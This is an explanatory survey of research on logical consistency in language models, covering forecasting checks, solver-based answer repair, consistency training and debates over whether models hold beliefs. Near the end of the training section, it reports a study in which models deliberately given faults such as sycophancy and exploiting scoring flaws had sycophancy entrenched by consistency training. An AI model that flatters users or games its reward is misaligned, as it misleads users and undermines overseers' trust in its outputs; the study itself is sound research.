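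Paleka and colleagues then used the corrected probabilities as forecasts. For each question, GPT-4o mini also forecast the negation, and they replaced its original forecast with the corrected one, repeating the correction for up to four rounds. They followed the same procedure with paraphrases and with the evidence check. The table gives the average profit on the news questions after four rounds.

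| Corrected for | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated violations of that rule, but it doubled those of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate.

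Accuracy can fall even when the trader's profit is guaranteed, because the guarantee covers the pair of forecasts, not each one. If it rains, moving the forecast for rain from 70% to 60% makes that forecast worse, and the improvement comes from the forecast for a dry day. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy on the original question only. If a model overlooks "not" and gives 80% to both an event and its negation, the correction changes a possibly good forecast to 50%. This may partly explain the result, since models often mishandle negated questions.

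Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase represents only about five questions, so both may be due to chance.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting forecasts for one check does not reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks. The evidence check is a partial exception, since correcting for it lowered the average profit on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by about 6%. But each round of correction also used three more forecasts, and averaging several forecasts often helps by itself. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved a newer forecaster's Brier score by 6.6% by averaging ten runs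 on the same questions.

### Newer models

That newer forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search, which Yuan and colleagues tested on questions published between May and July 2026. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 100%, but the root-mean-square error of GPT-5.1's sums was about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the error was about 47 points. GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question, so some of its forecasts may conflict because it found different articles.

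A violation doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% makes them consistent. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast, which was right, less accurate. Making all the forecasts consistent in this way improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by only 2.8%.

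*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current models apply the evidence rule to facts they have to infer. In one question type, the model reads a news source's track record, which suggests whether the source is careful or careless. In separate calls, it gives the probability that a claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose the source has a 60% chance of being careful, and the claim has a 90% chance of being true if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. The model's direct answer for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%.

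Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and this calculated one in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asks some questions in three wordings to estimate the *lasting* gap, the part that doesn't come from the wording.

| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
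| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two most consistent models were off by less than two percentage points on average and used the fewest reasoning tokens. The lasting gap can exceed the average gap because its formula gives more weight to large gaps. This affects DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was exact on most items but far off on a few. For Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3, the lasting gap was not clearly different from zero. The averages come from only 90 items, so small differences between models mean little.

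Potash's questions have exact answers, so he could check whether inconsistency is a sign of error. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually the worse one. For Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculated answer had the larger error on average.

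### Consistent and ignorant

A test can check every relation within a set of events instead of just a few chosen rules. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are consistent exactly when nobody can place bets against them that are sure to win. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this result to 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, including members of the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families. They divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of these ranges, each in a separate session.

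In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. The researchers scored each set of forecasts by how far at least one forecast would have to move to make the whole set consistent. The average score was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, and the other 13 models fell in between.

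Adding an irrelevant remark to the question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made even GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent, and some remarks increased the inconsistency about tenfold. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when all the questions are in context, but users normally ask one question at a time.

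More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the differences in accuracy were small, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, and some models may have seen the actual stock returns in training.

A forecaster who always said 50% would do badly on this test, scoring 25 points, because the probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 200%. But a forecaster who gave each range 25%, and added these up for the combinations, would be perfectly consistent without looking at any stock prices. So would one who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150%, an example from Andrews and Sarkar.

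## Can models be made consistent, and does that make them more accurate?

Software can remove nearly every contradiction from a set of answers without changing the model that gave them. Whether the answers also become more accurate depends largely on what information the software has besides the answers. Developers can also train the model to be more consistent, but this too may not make its answers more accurate.

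### Changing the cheapest set of answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a system around Macaw, the model that denied that magpies have wings. It works as follows:

1. Macaw answers yes/no questions about animals and plants, and the system stores each answer with the model's confidence in it.
2. The researchers supply rules that link the answers, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it.
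3. A program called a *weighted MaxSAT solver* looks for the set of answers with the lowest total cost. Changing an answer costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs the rule's penalty.
4. When the system asks a new question, it puts three related answers from the store into the prompt. Macaw wrongly said that swallows have gills, but got this right when the prompt included its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

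For example, suppose a model says that a dolphin is a fish (confidence 0.6), that it is a mammal (0.5), and that it has no gills (0.3). There are two rules, each with a penalty of 1: a fish is not a mammal, and a fish has gills. The "fish" answer is wrong and breaks both rules. The table shows the total penalty for each repair, both with these confidences and with the confidence in "fish" raised to 0.9.

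| Answers changed | Rules still broken | Cost with "fish" at 0.6 | Cost with "fish" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mammal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gills | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mammal and gills | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fish | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Changing "fish" together with another answer always carries a larger penalty than changing "fish" alone. At 0.6, the solver therefore changes only "fish", which makes all three answers right. At 0.9, the solver changes the two correct answers instead, because that carries a smaller penalty. The answers now describe the dolphin as a fish with gills that is not a mammal, so they are consistent but all wrong.

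The solver both corrected and introduced errors in Macaw's answers. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver correctly rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. But the solver also reversed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Rats have tails and catch mice, and the combined weight of several weak rules linking such traits to cats exceeded the model's confidence in its answer. Adding earlier answers to the prompt can also spread errors. When the prompt included Macaw's wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

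### Where the rules come from

BeliefBank needed 2,612 rules, which the researchers collected from existing databases and partly checked by hand. Few subjects have such a list. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the rules with a second model that judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They illustrate their system, ConCoRD, with a model whose first choice for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul.

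In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply the rules itself. Their system, REFLEX, asks a model why each possible answer to a question might be true. It then asks whether the model accepts each reason and whether the reasons entail the answer, and repeats this for each reason. It also adds the negation of every statement, then gives the network to a solver. In one case, the model accepted that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with more confidence about spiders. It also accepted that spiders don't give live birth, and the solver used the rest of the network to reject spiders, the wrong answer.

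The table shows percentages before and after each repair. Accuracy is the F1 score for BeliefBank and ConCoRD, and the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly for REFLEX. The two studies that used Macaw had different starting scores on nearly the same facts, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Information from outside the model | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
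| BeliefBank, random reminders about the same animal or plant | None | 72.5 → 72.3 | 69.3 → 77.8 |
| BeliefBank, solver | Collected rules | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 |
| BeliefBank, solver and relevant reminders | Collected rules | 72.5 → 97.0 | 69.3 → 86.6 |
| ConCoRD | A second model's judgments | 83.5 → 92.0 | 83.1 → 91.4 |
| ConCoRD with BeliefBank's rules | Collected rules | 83.5 → 93.4 | 83.1 → 86.2 |
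| REFLEX, EntailmentBank questions | Almost none | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX, OBQA questions | Almost none | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz questions | Almost none | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

These models are several years old and much weaker than current ones, but the results show that consistency and accuracy can change separately. Random reminders made Macaw more accurate but no more consistent. REFLEX removed most of the contradictions it found, yet its number of correct answers changed by at most about five on each test.

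BeliefBank's solver had the advantage of rules that people had checked. Its gain in accuracy also comes partly from how the facts were labelled, because the researchers labelled some by hand and used the same rules to label the rest. ConCoRD gained eight points without those rules, so it is better evidence that repair can improve accuracy. When Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD those rules instead, its answers became slightly more consistent but less accurate.

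REFLEX relied only on the outputs of a single model, apart from a few settings that the researchers tuned on labelled questions. If those outputs are wrong, the solver can make answers less accurate. The model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed its correct answer about deltas to a wrong one. Some of the model's rules were also bad. For example, it inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement.

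Reusing information a model already has can still help, as the random reminders show. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. A reminder that a poodle is a dog may prevent such a mistake. A solver can use the same kind of information if the model assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

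Correcting a few of a system's answers can also improve its other answers. In a brief trial, a person corrected the wrong answers in BeliefBank's store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points more than the corrections alone accounted for.

### Why consistency does not guarantee truth

Of the eight possible combinations of answers about the dolphin, five obey both rules, but only one of those five is true. More rules would exclude more combinations, but a false account of the world can satisfy any number of rules if it is coherent. A solver can choose between consistent sets of answers only by using the model's confidence or outside information.

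A model can also satisfy many rules by giving the same answer to every question. If it always answers no, it can't break an if-then rule, because it never affirms the first half. Kassner and colleagues added reverse rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or…", to discourage this, but a model that always answers no satisfies those too, because it also answers no when asked whether X has a tail. Instead, the penalty for overriding Macaw's confident yeses stops BeliefBank's solver from changing every answer to no. REFLEX does exclude constant answers, through a rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true. On EntailmentBank, leaving this rule out lowered consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, more than leaving out any other kind of rule.

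Nobody can check every combination of a model's answers. Each new yes/no statement doubles the number of combinations, so 100 statements have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Checking only groups of three, as a test of transitivity does, is easier, but 1,000 statements still form about 166 million groups. A solver can rule out many combinations at once instead of listing them all, although hard cases can still take exponentially long. There is also no limit to how many statements someone could ask a model about.

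Cheng and colleagues point out that improving one kind of consistency does not necessarily improve the others. Correcting forecasts for consistency under negation, for example, made them less consistent under the conditional rule. Researchers therefore have to choose which relations to test.

### Training on several answers at once

Ordinary training scores each answer by itself. In a paper arguing for a different approach, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a score for how well related answers fit together:

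training score = score on known answers + λ × consistency score

The consistency score is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets its weight. Pres and colleagues also keep the score based on known answers, because otherwise a model could avoid contradictions by giving empty or overcautious answers. The remedies for reversal and negation also train models on relations between answers, as do REPAIR's cleaned-up preferences.

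A consistency score can penalize correct answers if its rules are flawed. One rule from Pres and colleagues requires a model to give opposite verdicts on contradictory statements. Their example pairs "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan", which they treat as a new fact for the model to learn, with the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Both statements are false, so a model that correctly rejected both would break the rule.

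LoCo-LMs, a method that Calanzone and colleagues published in 2025, builds logical rules into the training score. According to Cheng and colleagues, it fine-tunes a model on a collection of facts and rules and encourages it to give probability only to answers that agree with them. Suppose the only rule is "P implies Q", and the model gives P a probability of 0.9 and Q 0.4. If the two answers are independent, the model breaks the rule, by accepting P and denying Q, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Training can reduce this by making Q more probable or P less probable. The rule alone does not determine which change is right, so the collection of facts has to determine it.

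A set of beliefs is *deductively closed* if it contains everything that those beliefs entail. Akyürek and colleagues introduced *deductive closure training* in 2024 to bring a model's beliefs closer to this. Pres and colleagues compare it to one round of finding the nearest distribution of answers that satisfies the rules, then training the model towards that distribution. It therefore changes a model's weights roughly as BeliefBank's solver changes a list of answers, and it can go wrong in the same way. If the nearest consistent answers describe a dolphin with gills, the model will learn to say that dolphins have gills.

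### Making answers and checks agree

The generator-validator gap offers another training signal. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gave "fruit" as the most likely way to continue "Olives are a kind of", but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, train a model to rank answers in the same order when it checks them as when it produces them. For each pair of answers, let a be the log-probability of "yes" when the model checks the answer it is more likely to produce, and b the same for the other answer. In its simplest form, the training loss is:

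loss = log(1 + e^(b − a))

The loss is small when a is well above b. The ranking comes entirely from the model, so this method adds no outside judgment about which answers are right.

RankAlign raises the correlation between the model's scores for producing and checking an answer by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is a perfect correlation. The abstract incorrectly describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. The rank score measures how high the right answers rank, and is 100 if they always come first. For the last two tasks, the correlation covers only right answers.

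| Task | Correlation | Rank score of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category, such as "insect" for a bee | 76.4 → 94.2 | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym that fits the context | 58.4 → 76.6 | 17.9 → near 0 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 6.1 → 60.0 | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| General-knowledge questions | 19.4 → 56.8 | 52.8 → 9.6 |

Rodriguez and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild, which is fair for categories but not for the general-knowledge questions. Gemma's approval rate for right answers also fell there, from 63.7% before training to 39.8% after. Training had little effect on the answer accuracy of two versions of Llama in the last two tasks.

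The gain in consistency carried over to new words and new wordings of the category task, but only sometimes to other tasks. Training on categories raised the correlation for synonyms by 13.4 points in Gemma and 11.8 in Llama. Training on general knowledge lowered Gemma's correlation for categories by 20.3 points and left Llama's almost unchanged.

Some of the gap may not be inconsistency at all. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right answers, and a model should approve both, but it has good reason to say "heart attack" more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this with an adjusted score:

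adjusted score = log P(answer, when asked for a right one) − log P(answer, when asked for a wrong one)

A common phrase is likely to be more probable in both cases, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of how common the phrase is. The method, FLORA, then trains the model's adjusted scores to follow its checks, which is the opposite direction from RankAlign. FLORA also trains on outside information, in the form of examples labelled right or wrong.

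The table shows these effects separately, as the percentage of pairs in which a model scored a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. All the figures use adjusted scores, and the FLORA column shows the better of FLORA's two versions.

| Task and model | Before training | Labels only | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 92.5 |
| Python exercises, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 94.2 |
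| Python exercises, Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 88.9 |

On categories, Gemma 2 9B scored 66.9% with unadjusted scores, and adjusting them raised this by 14 points without any training. Training on labels added seven more points, and aligning the answers with the checks added about four. On the Python exercises, alignment raised accuracy by almost ten points over labels alone for Gemma 4 but lowered it by five for Qwen. Answers and checks were more correlated with FLORA than with labels alone in all three rows, including Qwen's, where accuracy was lower.

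The models kept or improved their ability to check answers. But Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA only on new prompts from the tasks used in training, so it is unknown whether the gains extend to other kinds of questions. They also did not show that the model's most probable answer improves, and that is often the one a user sees.

An older remedy is to fine-tune a model only on cases where its answer and its check of that answer already agree. In the same study, a version of this method lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on an instruction-following test from 78.2% to 58.7%.

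### Training in a stable fault

Other recent training methods reward a model for giving the same answer when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Pres and colleagues apply this idea to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training can penalise a model for changing its answer to match the user's opinion when prompts differ only in that opinion.

Yet the same kind of training can make sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied consistency training without labels to models that researchers had deliberately given one of four faults. The training reduced some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. The effect depended on which behaviour stayed stable when the training procedure varied the prompt. If every version of a prompt contains the same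 opinion from the user, a model that always agrees with that opinion is consistent, so the training will reinforce its agreement.

Africa and Mani recommend removing such faults with other training first and testing the model for them again afterwards. They created the faults artificially, so ordinary models may respond differently.

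## Do contradictory answers show that models lack beliefs or cannot reason?

If someone's answer about Australia's capital changed every time we reworded the question, we would probably conclude that they had no settled view. Many language models behave like this. One argument is that belief requires at least some responsiveness to logic, so a system whose answers depend on wording has no beliefs.

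### How much consistency does belief require?

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) takes its criteria for belief from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. Under these criteria, a belief is a state that carries information, is separate from any desire, can combine with desires and other beliefs, and has some internal structure. Whoever holds it must respond to new information, categorise new beliefs, and show some logical consistency. All of these come in degrees, and under a very strict standard, much of what people sincerely say would not count as expressing a belief.

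The researchers tested two small models of about 100 million parameters each. On one set of questions, a model answered both paraphrases the same way in 69.5% of pairs, and on another set in only 25.8%. On statements from Leap-of-Thought, when a model correctly accepted a claim such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it was right about what followed, such as whether a viper has a brain, 85.6% of the time. But when it got the second statement wrong, it rejected the first, as the contrapositive requires, only 16.5% of the time.

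The 85.6% and 16.5% figures reflect the same contradictions, measured against different totals. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" but denies that a viper has a brain breaks both the rule that vertebrates have brains and its contrapositive. Such cases are a small share of the first statements the model accepted but a large share of the second statements it got wrong, which is why the 16.5% looks much worse.

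Hase and colleagues also edited the model to accept statements it had wrongly rejected, and its accuracy on statements that followed from them rose from 58% to about 75%. But when they reversed the model's answers one at a time, each edit also changed, on average, about 13% of its other answers on Leap-of-Thought, with no apparent pattern. They conclude that the models have belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". I give the editing results less weight than the paraphrase results, because an edit changes weights that many facts share, and the damage may reflect the editing method more than how the model's answers are connected.

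The usual reply is that people aren't consistent either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an experiment in which people often mistook 798 for odd although they could explain what an even number is. And no finite mind believes everything that follows from its beliefs, since even "Snow is white" has endless consequences, such as "Snow is white or it is Tuesday". These examples show that belief doesn't require perfect consistency, but changing one's mind because a sentence has a different verb is a worse inconsistency than missing a remote consequence, which is normal.

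Ward and colleagues adopt a behavioural criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that can be applied to each belief separately. By this criterion, a model believes P if it consistently answers with P, or with something that agrees with P, when asked directly. BERT-large might then have beliefs about capital cities, where its answers nearly always matched, but not about who owns what, where they often didn't.

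### One estimate behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its behaviour. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 patients. Some questions asked for the probability that the patient had chronic kidney disease, and others asked the model to make a decision or accept a bet. They did the same with games of Werewolf, in which players look for a hidden enemy, and with forecasts of social science experiments.

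The researchers used some of the answers to infer a number between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. This would fail if the answers depended mainly on the wording. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

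The researchers also presented the same decision in three ways, telling the model to act if the probability was above a third, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Such a model can say that an event is 40% likely and still refuse a bet worth taking at any probability above a third, even though both answers come from the same underlying estimate. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined this way.

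This is the best evidence that contradictory answers are compatible with belief, but it covers only one kind of consistency. All 16 questions concern the same event, so they don't test whether a model accepts what follows from its answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that models from the same GPT-5.6 family gave inconsistent probabilities for related events. A simple formula for calculating a patient's risk would also pass Smolin and Wilder's test, and few people would say it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

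A model's related beliefs may still be approximately coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments generally made them so.

A model may also form a separate belief in each conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If so, incompatible answers in two chats may be more like two people with the same education disagreeing than one person contradicting themselves.

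### Which models ought to be consistent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that the answer depends on what the model's training was for. They call a toaster *arational*, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is *irrational*, because the norms apply and that person breaks them. Their argument about models has three steps:

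1. A belief is defective if it is false. This distinguishes beliefs from other representations, such as imagining that one is a chef.
2. A model trained only to predict text has internal states whose purpose is to predict text. If the text contains contradictions, a model that reproduces them is doing its job, so its states are not beliefs and need not be coherent.
3. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new purpose, which is to be true. They can then be beliefs, and they ought to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

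On this view, BERT-large was not irrational when it completed "Birds cannot" with "fly", but a chat model that did the same might be. A contradiction alone can't show that a model has no beliefs, because only something with beliefs can be irrational in this sense.

They extend the argument to degrees of belief, which they measure by how likely the model is to agree:

degree of belief = probability of agreeing / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

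For example, a model that would agree 60% of the time, disagree 20% of the time and avoid the question otherwise has a degree of belief of 0.75. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability because breaking them makes a believer less accurate than necessary. The squared errors of the earlier forecasts, 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day, add up to 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 would lower these totals to 0.32 and 0.72.

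Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward answers they believe are true, and that those beliefs may be false. They also point out that a chat model has been trained both to predict text and to give answers that raters reward. When it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be consistent or successfully imitated inconsistent text, and its answers alone don't show which.

Hofweber and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder about what counts as evidence. For Hofweber and colleagues, the purpose of training matters, so two models that behave identically could differ in whether they have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder look only at whether belief predicts behaviour, so for their purposes the two models are the same.

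### Saying and believing

Even if a model has beliefs, its answers may not express them. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it may be true. Its two halves don't contradict each other, but people who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it. To infer contradictory beliefs from a model's contradictory answers, we have to assume that its answers are assertions of this kind.

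Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when spoken by a fictional person called Robin. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. The models also distinguished asserting something from reciting it. When Robin was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points in models that could reason before answering, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

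But the models did not seem to work this out from what Robin believed. In one situation, Robin believed a claim was false even though the evidence showed it was true. Most of the models ruled out the Moorean sentence when asked what she would say in that situation, but many of the same models included the situation when asked separately which one she might be in if she said the sentence. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and the written reasoning often cited a known rule about the paradox.

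These questions are about Robin, so they don't test whether a model believes its own assertions. Other experiments show more directly that a model's answers can differ from what its internal probabilities indicate. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models which word was more likely to come next and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave those words. The answers and probabilities often disagreed, even though both were highly accurate.

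Answers to yes/no questions can also conflict because a model is biased towards one of the words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten leading models and separated the effect of the verdict from the effects of the word and the order of the options. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or the order. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, current models still have strong biases of this kind, but correcting for how readily a model gives each answer may remove them.

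### Three explanations of failed reasoning

The argument about reasoning is similar. A model's failure on a reworded problem has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model may only have been matching familiar wording. It may have the ability to reason but use it unreliably (linguists call the ability *competence* and its use *performance*). Or it may store related facts separately, with no process that joins them.

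| Explanation | Harder wordings | Written reasoning | Facts in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Accuracy depends on how familiar the wording and subject are, even if the logic is the same | Helps if it turns the problem into familiar steps | Help little if the problem still looks unfamiliar |
| Unreliable performance | Errors increase with the number of steps and with awkward answer formats | Helps by spreading the work over more steps | Help by removing the need to recall them |
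| Separate stores | Errors occur when the wording leads to the wrong store | Helps if the model can write down a fact from one store and use it with another | Remove most of the failures |

Separate stores best explain the reversal curse, since models reverse facts almost perfectly in context but hardly ever after fine-tuning on one order. Howe and Wingate (2026) found in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that models can learn parallel representations of the same concept, for example in different languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025) reports that even for the best models, fewer than half of the questions answered correctly in at least one of two languages were answered correctly in both. That is less separation than it sounds, because a model that gets 30% of the questions right in each language, and two-thirds of those right in both, would score half on this measure.

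But separate stores can't explain why models overlook "not" when the relevant document is in the prompt. Unreliable performance better explains GPT-5.4's trouble with nested negation, which high reasoning effort largely removed. Pattern matching could also explain that result, because nested negations are rare in ordinary text as well as hard to track.

Appeals to hidden competence could excuse any failure, so they need a limit. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against assuming that every failure shows a lack of ability, since something incidental to the task may be responsible. Researchers can check this by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the model succeeds. Ahmad and colleagues did so by realigning a model's Arabic activations, and its verdicts improved. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*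 (2023) suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model gives to text. Berglund and colleagues examined GPT-3's probabilities for reversed facts and found no sign of hidden knowledge.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers* and found that the models often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly. The researchers take this to suggest that the models have the knowledge but don't always retrieve it. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, as with BERT-large. Higher scores are also ambiguous. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model can solve a wider range of ordering problems without showing competence across the whole family.

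No single explanation covers all of these failures, so it makes little sense to ask whether contradictions in general show that models can't reason.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models the same problems about everyday events. In one, coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the coffee get warmer or colder? People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time, but fewer than 1% did when stew replaced the coffee. Models made similar errors. People averaged 71% overall, while DeepSeek R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

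People who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so inattention doesn't explain all their errors. But some may have understood the story differently. If the food in the story is stew, it is natural to assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat it.

The researchers then switched off attention heads in 15 models. Heads that responded to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain, contributed more to the models' human-like errors than heads that responded to relations such as "north of". This is evidence of pattern matching in those models, but only indirect evidence about people. The researchers could not examine the strongest models this way.

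Models compare less well with people on survey questions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that changes such as typing errors altered models' answers but not people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by only 0.42. The rewordings seem to have changed the meaning, so people's larger shift may have been the better response.

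None of these studies tests logically equivalent questions as CRTBench does. No known study compares people and models on the same items for reversed facts or for questions entailed by earlier answers. Such a comparison would also have to test people and models under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither.

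### What can a user infer from one answer?

A user doesn't have to settle whether models have beliefs. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, we can learn from a dictionary without supposing that it knows anything. The user needs to know how often the answers are right and whether asking again helps to identify the wrong ones.

In Hase and colleagues' results on the first set of questions, the model gave matching answers to 91.8% of paraphrase pairs when its original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. These figures and the overall rate of 69.5% imply that about 27% of its original answers were right. The chance that an original answer was right rose only to about 35% if a paraphrase produced the same answer, and fell to about 7% if it produced a different one.

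For a model that is right 90% of the time but otherwise behaves the same way, a matching answer would raise the chance that the original answer is right to 93%, and a different one would lower it to 66%. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check another source, but agreement is only weak further evidence that the answer is right.

A user may learn more about a model from a stated probability than from a yes or no. In Smolin and Wilder's best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting the model's other answers as all of its other responses combined. It is therefore a good guide to the model's behavior, though it may be inaccurate.

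A model that answers a question correctly may still get the consequences of that answer wrong. It is better to build on an answer in the same chat, where the model can use it, and to check it by asking again in a new chat, where the first answer can't influence the second.
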